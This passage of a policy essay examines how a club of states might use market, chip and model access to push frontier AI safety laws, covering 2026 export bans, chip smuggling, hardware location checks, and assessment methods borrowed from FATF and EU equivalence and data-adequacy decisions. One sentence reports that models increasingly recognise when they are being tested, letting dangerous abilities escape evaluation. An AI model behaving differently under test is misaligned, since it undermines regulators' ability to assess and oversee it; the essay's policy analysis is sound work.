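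Allied governments had lost access along with everyone else. On 17 June President Macron led talks among G7 leaders and technology executives at Evian on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

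Washington relaxed the ban in steps, beginning with a partial release to some American companies, which Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported on 26 June in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations at first, and Anthropic was still working with the government to add international partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the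 Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The terms that ended the ban concerned misuse, so they were closer to safety rules than the conditions on chips were. But they bound only one company. They set no conditions for France, so it could not have regained access to Fable 5 by changing its own laws. The ban was also poorly targeted, because Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones. To withhold models only from outsiders, a club would need developers to verify their customers in advance, as banks do.

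Months later, in mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and foreign governments had little idea of the terms. The unknowns included which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Whether outsiders have substitutes

Most countries would struggle to replace American chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered processors suited to AI. It also cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent.

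Among countries outside the club, China has the best chance of building the whole supply chain itself. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Both figures need caution, since Kessler was defending the controls and the second was only a plan. Even if Huawei met its target, it would still trail Nvidia, which sells millions of chips a year and whose best chips are more powerful than the 910C.

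Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, under severe export restrictions, and claimed that it rivalled leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. A chip shortage evidently doesn't cause an equal lag in models, though it can still limit how many experiments a company runs and how many customers it serves.

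Belfield's proposals assume that progress will continue to depend heavily on ever more compute. He says they would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed that. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

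Countries that only want to use AI can more easily do without restricted chips, because they can download models whose weights Chinese and other developers have published and run the smaller ones on conventional servers. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold. Withholding chips therefore puts most pressure on governments that want to host frontier training or very large data centres. These governments also host, or hope to host, the developers a safety club most needs to reach.

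### Smuggling, and checking where a chip is

American prosecutors broke up a smuggling network that had used false shipping papers and handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,300 chips. Belfield, writing before the case, judged smuggling to be relatively small, and it is small compared with the whole market.

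If all 5,300 smuggled chips reached one data centre and worked at a third of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in a little over two months. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take them nearly two years. Smuggling on this scale could thus defeat a rule aimed at models of the size the EU regulates, but would hardly keep anyone at the frontier.

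Belfield thinks random inspections would catch most large diversions. If smugglers removed 5,000 chips from a registered stock of a million, inspectors who looked for 600 chips chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But they would need permission to enter the buyers' data centres, and they couldn't work out from one missing chip where the others had gone.

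Checking a chip's location remotely would help enforce these conditions. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. A chip sold to Singapore but running in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a software version of this check as achievable soon. It would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, and the H100 already has a secure area that could run it. More research is needed to make the check hard to defeat for an owner who can open up the chip.

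A location check would not show who was using the chip. A company in Shenzhen could rent a chip in Singapore, so the November rule applies to data centres and their customers as well as to shipments.

Chips that could enforce rules are further away. In one design, a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires, so a regulator could disable smuggled chips by not renewing their licences. Engineers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and chipmakers would need another four years to deploy enough of the chips. If they began now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034, by which time chipmaking may be less concentrated. Governments would also have to buy chips that a foreign power could turn off, and the events of June will have made European governments warier of that.

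### Whether suppliers will give up the sales

Refusing to sell chips is expensive, and Heim and colleagues warn that their club could significantly damage the American chip industry and weaken the country's lead in technology. The H200 decision shows how a government may respond to such costs. The Trump administration chose a share of the revenue over denying China a powerful chip, even though it regards China as its main rival.

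A safety condition would be harder to maintain than the American controls. Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea cooperate with those controls because they are allies of the United States and worry about China. Pax Silica, the newer US-led grouping on chip supply, is also based on alliances. Under a safety condition, these suppliers would have to refuse good customers in friendly countries, such as Brazil or Switzerland, because those countries had passed no frontier AI law. Each supplier would have a reason to keep selling while the others refused.

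American policy has also changed direction too often to support such a bargain. Belfield wrote in 2024 that export controls would probably grow stricter. Since then, one administration has introduced a worldwide system, and the next has abandoned it, allowed more sales to China and then imposed licence requirements on five more countries. A government would want to know that the offer of chips would outlast one American president's term before it passed an expensive safety law in return.

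### How the threat weakens over time

In the earlier example, a state with a leading developer would lose 7 more by adopting the rule than it would gain in safety and recognition, and would lose 14 if it lost all the club's benefits. If the members control 90 per cent of those benefits, they can threaten it with a loss of 12.6, so it joins. If its own chipmakers learn to make up half of that loss, the threat falls to 6.3 and the state stays out. This could happen even while the club makes nearly all the world's best chips, because the threat depends on how well the state can manage with the next best.

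Carrying out the threat speeds this up. If each year without foreign chips leads the outsider to replace another tenth of its original loss, the threatened loss falls from 12.6 to about 7.6 after four years and 6.3 after five. By then the outsider has no reason to join, and it may have chips to sell to other states that the club has shut out. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why members should probably offer access on clear terms before denying it, since denial gives outsiders a reason and time to build substitutes. Chips are somewhat harder to replace because an outsider has to match a new generation every few years.

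Denying access can also reduce what regulators can see. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and models running on private computers. It expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of them where auditors could check their work. A club could do this by renting computing power to outsiders that accept oversight, while keeping the chips at home. Members could still cut off a customer that broke the rules, and outsiders would have less need to build their own supply. But customers would depend on foreign data centres, a kind of dependence European lawmakers objected to in June. Customers would therefore probably insist on a treaty limiting the grounds for cutting them off.

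## Deciding whether a foreign safety regime is comparable

A club that withholds access to markets, chips or models has to decide which outsiders meet its conditions. Few governments would agree to copy the club's law, so to attract members it would also have to admit comparable regimes, meaning foreign rules that give about the same protection by other means. Officials could compare the text of the rules, the burden on developers, the regulator's capacity to enforce, or the risk that remains after regulation. A regime can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

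### Four things to compare

Suppose a club requires developers to file a safety case, which costs them €40 million. Its regulator examines every model and catches nine in ten of the dangerous ones. Three other states ask the club to accept their rules. The first has copied the club's law word for word but has staff to examine only three models in ten. The second requires no safety case, but its inspectors can halt releases and work inside the large companies, which build eight in ten of the dangerous models. Both states catch nine in ten of the dangerous models they examine. The third makes every developer wait nine months while officials check the model's answers only for forbidden political opinions.

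| Regime | Same text as the club's law | Cost to a developer | Models examined | Dangerous models stopped, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The club's own | Yes | €40 million | All | 9 |
| Copied law, few staff | Yes | €40 million | 3 in 10 | About 3 |
| Inspectors inside companies | No | €25 million | 8 in 10 | About 7 |
| Review of political content | No | €60 million | All | Almost none |

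An official who compared the texts of the laws would admit only the state with the copied law, even though it lets about seven dangerous models through. If the official compared costs, the state that reviews political content would also qualify. If the official counted the models examined, only the state that reviews political content would qualify. The official would prefer the state with inspectors inside companies only when comparing results.

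The right comparison depends on the club's aim. If it wants to stop foreign rivals from undercutting its developers, the burden matters most, and the state with inspectors fails because its developers save €15 million. If it wants to protect people, it should compare the remaining risk and welcome a cheaper way of achieving the same safety. World trade law, under which a foreign programme can qualify if it is comparable in effectiveness, and the EU's decisions on foreign data protection both tend to put results ahead of wording. But results are much harder to observe than texts, and a club would need some way of judging them.

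### How the Financial Action Task Force scores a country twice

FATF gives each country two sets of grades for its controls on money laundering. Experts from several other governments first check whether its laws and institutions meet each of FATF's 40 recommendations, such as making the financing of terrorism a crime. They grade it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each. They then grade its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 practical outcomes, such as investigating and punishing money launderers.

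FATF (2022) compared the two sets for 120 countries and territories assessed since 2013. On average, they earned one of the top two grades on 76 per cent of the recommendations but only 21 per cent of the outcomes. FATF's own members, mostly large economies, averaged 85 and 43 per cent, while countries that belong only to its regional sister bodies averaged 73 and 14 per cent. About half of the countries had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were using them effectively. Trager and colleagues quote the 76 per cent score, which covers only laws, in support of their certification scheme.

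FATF has since begun a new round of assessments. Counting the good grades in the table that FATF (2026) published for the first seven countries gives these totals:

| Country | Recommendations with a top-two grade, out of 40 | Outcomes with a top-two grade, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
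| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Austria and Latvia have equally good laws on paper, yet Latvia does well on ten outcomes and Austria on three. Malaysia has a perfect score for its laws but falls short on five outcomes. Much of Belgium's trouble is a lack of money, which its statutes don't reveal. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) describes investigators so short of resources that they favour cases with easily seized assets over complex ones.

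A club that borrowed this method would have to decide where to set the pass mark. FATF sets its own to catch the worst performers. Under the criteria it described in 2022, a country was considered for public listing if, for example, it was rated low on six outcomes, or low or moderate on nine with at least two lows. Belgium, with nine moderates and no lows, would not have been considered. A club that instead required good ratings on six outcomes would admit Serbia and Malaysia but reject Austria and Belgium, a result the rest of the EU could hardly accept.

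Several of the assessors' working rules would transfer well to AI. Under the method FATF (2022) adopted for the new round, a country must prove that its system works, and assessors must treat missing evidence as a sign that it does not. This applies the principle of affirmative safety to governments. Draft laws count only if they take effect before the assessors' visit ends. Voluntary codes do not count towards the score for laws, but they can support the score for outcomes.

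The outcome grades still do not measure how much crime remains, since assessors do not estimate how much money criminals launder. FATF also warns assessors to be cautious about comparing countries' statistics, because countries and their data differ so much. Governments also prepare for inspections. In a sample of 59 assessment reports, nearly two thirds of the countries had completed a risk assessment within a year of the assessors' visit.

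A decade of grading has not closed the gap between technical compliance and effectiveness. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index 2024*, which calculates its own averages from FATF's grades, puts effectiveness at 28 per cent, down from 30 per cent in 2021, while technical compliance has risen by 12 percentage points since 2013. Some of the fall in effectiveness may come from the addition of newly assessed countries. But governments under pressure evidently find it easier to pass laws than to make them work, and an AI club should expect the same.

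### How the EU recognises foreign financial rules

In finance, the European Commission can decide that a foreign country's rules for some part of the industry are equivalent to the EU's. European regulators can then rely on that country's supervisors instead of checking the same firms again. By July 2019 the Commission had made more than 280 such decisions, covering over 30 countries.

The criteria vary from law to law, but the European Commission's *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017) lists three typical ones. The foreign rules must be legally binding, the country's authorities must supervise and enforce them effectively, and they must achieve the same results as the EU's rules, though the wording may differ. These criteria correspond to the text, capacity and remaining risk in the earlier example. The list omits burden because the EU's main concern is the stability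 of its financial system.

The Commission can recognise only some of a country's rules or authorities, set an expiry date, or attach conditions. In 2016 it accepted American supervision of clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives, on condition that the most important ones met specific requirements for collecting collateral. The clearing houses' own rules could thus fill a gap in American law.

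The weakness of the EU's equivalence system is that a country can meet every criterion and still be refused. The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) calls each decision a "unilateral and discretionary act". Besides the criteria, the Commission considers sanctions, tax policy and other foreign-policy priorities, and in some cases how the other country treats European firms. It recognised Switzerland's stock exchanges for one year from the start of 2018, extended this by six months, and let it lapse in June 2019 because talks on a wider treaty between Switzerland and the EU had stalled, not because of the quality of Swiss supervision. Switzerland retaliated by barring trade in Swiss shares on EU exchanges.

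The Commission has a case for keeping its freedom to refuse or withdraw recognition. If it relies on foreign supervisors and they fail, Europeans bear the losses, so it wants to be able to withdraw quickly. For the same reason, it asks more of countries whose firms matter most to European markets. *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation* (Deslandes, Dias and Magnus, 2019) describes this as a demand for "stronger assurances" from "high-impact" countries. In AI, those would be the United States and China, whose developers pose the greatest competitive threat to European ones. But a government deciding whether to pass an expensive safety law in return for access would notice that the EU could refuse or withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to safety.

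The Commission says that equivalence is of limited use where foreign rules do not exist or are markedly less effective. Most countries have no frontier AI law to assess. Those that do would all have to specify who must prove what, to whom, before which event, and with what penalty for failing.

### Four AI regimes compared

| Regime | Who must prove what | Before which event | To whom | Heaviest penalties |
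|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of models with systemic risk: that they have tested the model and reduced its risks | Putting the model on the EU market | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
| California | Large frontier developers: that they have a safety framework and have assessed catastrophic risks | Releasing a new model | The public; the state's emergency office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
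| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Releasing a new model | The public; a new office in the financial regulator receives incident reports | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |
| China | Providers of public services that could influence opinion: that training data and answers meet content and security rules | Opening the service to the public | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

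None of the four meets the standard of affirmative safety, but they fall short in different ways.

China requires a company to complete an assessment and filing before it opens a chatbot to the public, which is the right timing. But the assessment mostly covers different risks. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on risks such as subversive content, discrimination and infringement of commercial rights, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be able to help an expert design a weapon. The rules also exempt companies that do not offer their systems to the public.

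The EU's law covers the right subject, but the Commission does not have to approve a model before release. The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it promise to set their own limits for acceptable risk, to go ahead only if a model stays within them, and to send the Commission a report on each model at about the time of release. The Commission can then demand changes or restrict the model. Meta refused to sign, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Under FATF's rule on voluntary codes, the code would not count toward the EU's score for laws.

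California can fine a company for violating its own safety framework, but this law does not let the state block a model. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. However, California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The EU's and China's laws largely do not cover such models, because the EU's applies to models on the market and China's applies to public services.

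Thresholds and reporting deadlines differ too. A model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not California's threshold of 10²⁶, so its developer could have to give the Commission a full risk assessment and give California nothing. New York uses California's threshold but requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

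The EU probably could not call California's current regime equivalent. It could instead follow its decision on clearing houses and recognise the regime only for developers that also sign the European code. California's law already allows a limited equivalence decision, under which the emergency office may accept incident reports made under a federal rule that it finds substantially equivalent or stricter.

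These answers all come from the laws and the code, so they would cover only technical compliance, the first of FATF's two assessments. Even that would be hard to complete for the EU. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) finds that the AI Act remains very procedural and leaves much open, so its strictness in practice depends on how officials apply it.

There is still too little evidence to rank the four regimes by remaining risk. The European Commission and California have had less than a year to enforce their rules, and New York has yet to start. In China, neither the number of registered services nor Baidu's long wait for approval shows how many applicants regulators turned down or what harm they prevented.

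### What assessors would struggle to find out

More years of enforcement would give an assessor only limited help, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one regime leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves 0.1 per cent. The first has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second a 99 per cent chance, so ten years without one would barely help an assessor work out which regime was ten times safer. FATF's assessors at least have prosecutions and confiscations to examine every year. In a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that frameworks for managing AI risk have "limited quantitative benchmarks".

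Assessors could give every regulator the same model with deliberately planted faults and count how many each one finds. Testing laboratories already check one another's work in a similar way. This would be more informative than looking at how often a regulator finds problems that developers missed, since a low rate might mean either that the developers are careful or that the regulator is careless. The test would measure a regulator's skill, but not whether it is willing to stop a national champion.

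Any result would also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete went from ones that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. Developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, so a model can change between the test and the assessor's visit. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a regulator can run an approved test correctly and still miss a dangerous ability. FATF assessed Belgium in 2015 and again in 2025. An AI club on that timetable would be relying on judgements about technology several generations old. It would do better to copy the EU's time-limited decisions and make recognition expire after a year or two.

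Secrecy is a further obstacle. The best evidence that a regime works is what its regulator tested, what it found and how the developer fixed any problems, but publishing this could help attackers and commercial rivals. California therefore lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish. If assessors followed FATF's rule and treated missing evidence as failure, the countries with the most advanced developers could receive the worst ratings, because those developers have the most sensitive information to protect. As a compromise, vetted assessors could read a sample of files in the regulator's offices without taking copies. This would let them judge whether officials had asked good questions, without learning how to build the model.

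The United States poses a different difficulty because its states have frontier laws and the federal government does not. FATF tells assessors to count state and local measures as well as national ones, and it grades each EU country separately even where EU law applies to all of them. An assessor could credit the United States with California's law, but would have to check which American developers it covers. The club could also recognise California alone, as the EU sometimes recognises only some of a country's authorities. That would reward California for acting when the federal government had not, but Congress could end the arrangement by overriding state laws, as one Senate draft proposed.

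Many of the governments judging whether a regime is comparable would have a stake in the result. Governments that review one another's money-laundering controls mostly want the same thing, but in an AI club, a state with a struggling developer would gain by finding a rival developer's home regime inadequate and shutting that developer out. Allies might instead overlook faults in each other's regimes, and both could happen in the same club.

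### A neutral assessor or a national one

A government that does its own assessments answers to the people who would suffer if it were wrong. It can act as soon as it has new evidence, without first agreeing on a standard with anyone, and can use intelligence that it would never give to an international body. For a small group of allies, national assessments may be enough. But if thirty members each assessed the other 29, they would need 870 assessments, many of them done by officials with little experience of frontier models, and every verdict would be open to the kind of bargaining Switzerland faced.

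A common assessor would need only thirty assessments and would apply one standard to every country. Outsiders would have more reason to trust it, particularly China, which is unlikely to change its laws to satisfy an American or European official. Its members would still try to influence it. Trager and colleagues suggest a board that includes technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier developers, partly to keep governments from using the body for unrelated political ends. Such a board could be slow to agree and might settle on a low standard that most members already met.

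Crum describes a looser model called experimentalist governance, which may suit a technology as uncertain as AI. Countries keep their own rules, watch one another's results and copy what works, and none sets the standard for the rest. The model depends on reliable information about results, which a common assessor could supply even if governments gave it no power over trade.

The most promising arrangement is probably for a neutral body to grade foreign safety regimes and for governments to decide on access. The body would publish separate scores for laws and results, and mark where it lacked evidence. Each member would decide how to respond to a low score, and would have to give public reasons for shutting out a country with a high one. Governments could still exclude a country for political reasons, but that country could cite its scores in response.

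## Data-protection adequacy decisions as a model for recognising AI regimes

Since 2000, the EU has been assessing how well other countries' legal systems protect personal data. Companies may not send personal data from the EU to a country that protects it poorly unless they arrange safeguards of their own. An adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds a country's protection good enough, lifts that restriction, so data can go to South Korea as freely as to France. This is the closest working system to the certification of jurisdictions that researchers propose for AI, but judges have twice struck down its most valuable approval, the one for the United States.

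### How the Commission approves a country

The procedure comes from Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers transfers of personal data to third countries and international organisations. Besides a country's privacy law, the Commission considers whether the country respects the rule of law and human rights, when its police and intelligence services can see personal data, and whether people can go to court over misuse. It also looks for an independent regulator with real powers, and for rules on passing the data on to another country.

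The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* describes four steps. The Commission proposes a decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, then gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it. The European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to withdraw a decision at any time if they think the Commission has exceeded its powers.

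Approval is meant to last only as long as the country protects data adequately. The Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision, immediately in urgent cases, and then talk to the other government about restoring protection. Withdrawal is not retroactive, and companies can still transfer data by other legal means.

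### The meaning of "essentially equivalent"

For years the law did not define "adequate". The definition came from a complaint that Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, made after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Schrems asked the Irish privacy regulator to stop Facebook sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate, partly because the Commission had already declared American protection adequate.

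In *Schrems* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that a foreign country can protect data by different means from the EU's, but the protection must be "essentially equivalent" in practice. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies could get round EU law by processing Europeans' data abroad. This argument about regulatory arbitrage would apply to AI safety rules almost unchanged.

The judgment also requires national regulators to examine a citizen's complaint even when the Commission has approved the country. A regulator cannot overturn the approval, but it must be able to take its doubts to a national court. That court can refer them to the Court of Justice, which alone can annul the decision. Because privacy is a fundamental right, the judges said they would review the Commission's findings strictly.

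### Who has passed, and how long it took

Seventeen adequacy decisions are in force, covering sixteen countries and territories and one international body, the European Patent Organisation. The early ones went to small neighbours such as Andorra, Jersey and the Faroe Islands, and to Switzerland, Canada, Argentina, Israel, Uruguay and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil followed between 2019 and 2026. The sixteen are a small share of the countries with privacy laws, which already numbered 109 in 2015.

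Approval can take years. In January 2017 the Commission announced that it would pursue talks with Japan and South Korea. Japan got its decision after two years and South Korea after almost five, in December 2021. The formal stage can be much shorter. Brazil's lasted from 5 September 2025 to 26 January 2026, when Brazil also approved the EU, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and Brazil National Data Protection Authority adopted mutual adequacy decisions* (2026).

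Some adequacy decisions are partial. Canada's covers only private organisations subject to its federal privacy act, and the American one covers only companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles. Most have no end date. The Commission renewed the British one in December 2025, but only until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years (CADE Project, *Commission renews data adequacy decisions*).

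Adequacy reviews have been slow compared with the pace of AI development. In January 2024, the Commission published its first review of the eleven decisions adopted under the GDPR's predecessor, the oldest of which dated from 2000. Its first review of South Korea's decision appeared in July 2026, more than four and a half years after approval.

### Three attempts to approve the United States

The United States had no general privacy law for the Commission to assess, so each arrangement with the country has relied on companies' promises, which federal agencies enforce.

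| Arrangement | In force | Companies taking part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000–2015 | Over 4,500 | Struck down in the first *Schrems* case |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | Over 5,300 | Struck down in the second *Schrems* case |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Over 3,700 in November 2026 | Upheld by the EU's General Court in 2025; appeal pending |

Safe Harbour bound companies but not the American government. If national security law required a company to hand over data, the company had to ignore the privacy principles, and Europeans had no court to complain to. In November 2013 the Commission reported that intelligence agencies were reaching Europeans' data through the scheme and that many certified companies did not fully comply. It concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue as it was, but that revoking it would hurt businesses on both sides of the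 Atlantic, so it opened talks with Washington. Two years later the EU Court of Justice cited these findings when it struck the scheme down.

Privacy Shield added American assurances about surveillance and provided for an official to handle European complaints. The Court of Justice annulled it in July 2020, again because of surveillance and weak remedies (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The Commission approved a replacement three years later.

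For that replacement, President Biden limited surveillance by executive order and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the new framework. He argued that the review court depended on the American executive and that the intelligence agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025), it found enough safeguards in the order and accompanying regulation, including the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges.

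Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out his four grounds, including the objections that no statute created the review court and that the president can secretly add to the permitted reasons for bulk collection. The Court of Justice had not ruled by late November 2026.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the companies' promises. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (noyb, 2026), published by Schrems's campaign group, argues that the European Commission cited the FTC 259 times in its adequacy decision and should now withdraw it. The EDPB asked for a review in July. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data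 Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials from both sides told a conference in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework, and that the American official said the FTC could still enforce the promises. Schrems was drafting a new challenge. A court is also considering the president's dismissal of two members of the board that oversees the privacy effects of American surveillance, a case discussed in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

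Noyb is a party to the dispute and the officials were defending their own agreement, but the approval clearly depends on American institutions that a president or the Supreme Court can change faster than the Commission reviews them.

### What approval has achieved

*Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of the effect on trade. It examines the 14 decisions made up to 2020 using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance. After approval, digital trade between the EU and the approved country rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to other trade. Approved countries also traded more with one another, since European data can move among them too, but only if the United States was one of them.

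The April 2025 draft by Ferracane and colleagues gives some reason to think that approval caused the increase. Before the decisions, digital trade with the countries that later won approval did not differ significantly from trade with the others, and a clear gap opened in the second year after approval. They add that the Commission's justice department, which is somewhat removed from trade lobbying, makes the decisions. But the Commission considers trade when choosing which countries to consider for approval, so part of the increase may reflect commercial ties that were already deepening.

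A gain of 7 to 9 per cent also reflects how mild the penalty for non-approval is. Companies in unapproved countries can still receive European data by signing contracts, so approval saves them paperwork without opening a closed market. An AI club that refused unapproved models altogether would exert much more pressure.

The evidence that adequacy changes foreign law is only suggestive. The number of countries with privacy laws rose from 76 in mid-2011 to 109 in 2015, but only a dozen had adequacy decisions by early 2017, and the Commission also cited consumers' concern for their privacy as a reason for the rise. American responses are easier to trace because each followed a European judgment. However, they came from the executive, and noyb says the Biden administration created the review court because legislation had failed. The United States did not pass a general privacy law during fifteen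 years of Safe Harbour or after the two annulments that followed.

### Commercial and diplomatic weight

The European Commission chooses which countries to consider for an adequacy decision. Its *Exchanging and Protecting Personal Data in a Globalised World* (2017) lists four criteria: the EU's trade with the country, the volume of personal data flowing there, the country's role as a privacy pioneer in its region, and the overall political relationship. Only the third has much to do with how well the country protects personal data.

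ITIF, a Washington think tank often critical of EU technology rules, complains in *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023) that the EU reveals very little about how it ranks candidates or carries out assessments. It sees bias in the doubts some Europeans raised about the United Kingdom, which had applied EU law until it left. Ferracane and colleagues observe in their draft that many countries have modelled laws on the GDPR without winning approval, while the United States has won it three times without such a law. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* reports that the Brazilian decision was part of a broader trade partnership.

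In the Commission's defence, these criteria only decide which countries are assessed, and a country must still pass the legal test. The Court of Justice can also strike down an approval influenced by politics, as it has done twice. But Article 45 gives countries no right to an assessment, so one with good laws but little trade can wait indefinitely.

### Finding a standard for frontier safety

When the Court of Justice defined adequacy, the EU already had a twenty-year-old privacy directive and a Charter that makes data protection a fundamental right, so the judges could compare American practice with settled law. The nearest European equivalent for frontier AI is the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk and the voluntary code that supports them, which are little more than a year old.

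If the EU applied its adequacy test to AI now, it would have to accept any regime that made developers test their models, reduce the risks and report to a regulator. It could not insist on affirmative safety, because it doesn't require that of European developers. A club of states would likewise have to adopt affirmative safety itself before requiring it of other countries.

Data and models also tend to move in opposite directions. An adequacy decision governs data leaving the EU, usually sent by a company that European regulators can fine, whereas a foreign chatbot enters the EU, often from a company with no office there. The GDPR's method therefore applies most directly to exports such as chips, rented compute and model weights. A supplier could freely serve any approved country but would be liable if it served another without safeguards. As under the GDPR, approved countries would also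 need rules on onward transfer, so that they could not become transit points for smuggled chips.

### Who would police the approvals

The Commission had commercial reasons to keep Safe Harbour despite its known faults, and would probably have done so if the Court of Justice had not struck it down. An AI club would be similarly tempted to keep recognising a faulty regime in any country whose models its members' businesses relied on.

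Schrems could bring his case because EU law gives every person a right to the protection of their own data. Someone who fears that a foreign model could help terrorists faces the same danger as everyone else, and European courts rarely let individuals challenge general measures that do not affect them in particular. An AI clause would therefore have to name bodies that can bring a case. In the EU these could be the national AI regulators and the AI Act's scientific panel, whose independent experts can already alert the Commission to dangerous models. The panel could also give opinions on foreign AI regimes, as the EDPB does on foreign privacy regimes. States outside the EU do not share its courts, so a wider club would need arbitrators or would have to rely on each member's own judges.

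Latombe's case depended on who appoints and dismisses officials, whether a body must be established by statute, and whether agencies need permission in advance. Judges could examine a foreign AI regulator in the same way, asking whether it can legally block a release and whether ministers can overrule it. They could not easily tell whether its tests would uncover a model's hidden ability to design weapons, so they would need a neutral assessor's scores for that.

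Safe Harbour's central fault could easily recur in AI. A club might approve the United States because of promises made by American developers, and the American government might then exempt a favoured company from testing on national security grounds. Assessors would have to examine the government's powers to grant such exemptions, as the European judges examined its surveillance powers.

The requirement for an independent regulator would be even harder to meet. Noyb reads the *Slaughter* ruling as giving the president power over all executive bodies. If that is right, he could dismiss the head of any new federal AI agency who blocked a politically important model, and a clause copied from Article 45 might disqualify the United States from the start. The club could instead ask for safeguards that do not depend on regulators' job security, such as published reasons for each release and access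 for foreign assessors. These would give weaker protection, but demanding formal independence would exclude the country with the most advanced developers.

### The equivalent of contract clauses

When a country has no adequacy decision, companies mostly rely on the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. Multinationals can use binding internal rules that privacy regulators approve. Both are expensive, especially for small firms, and companies have to draft new clauses whenever they change what they do with the data.

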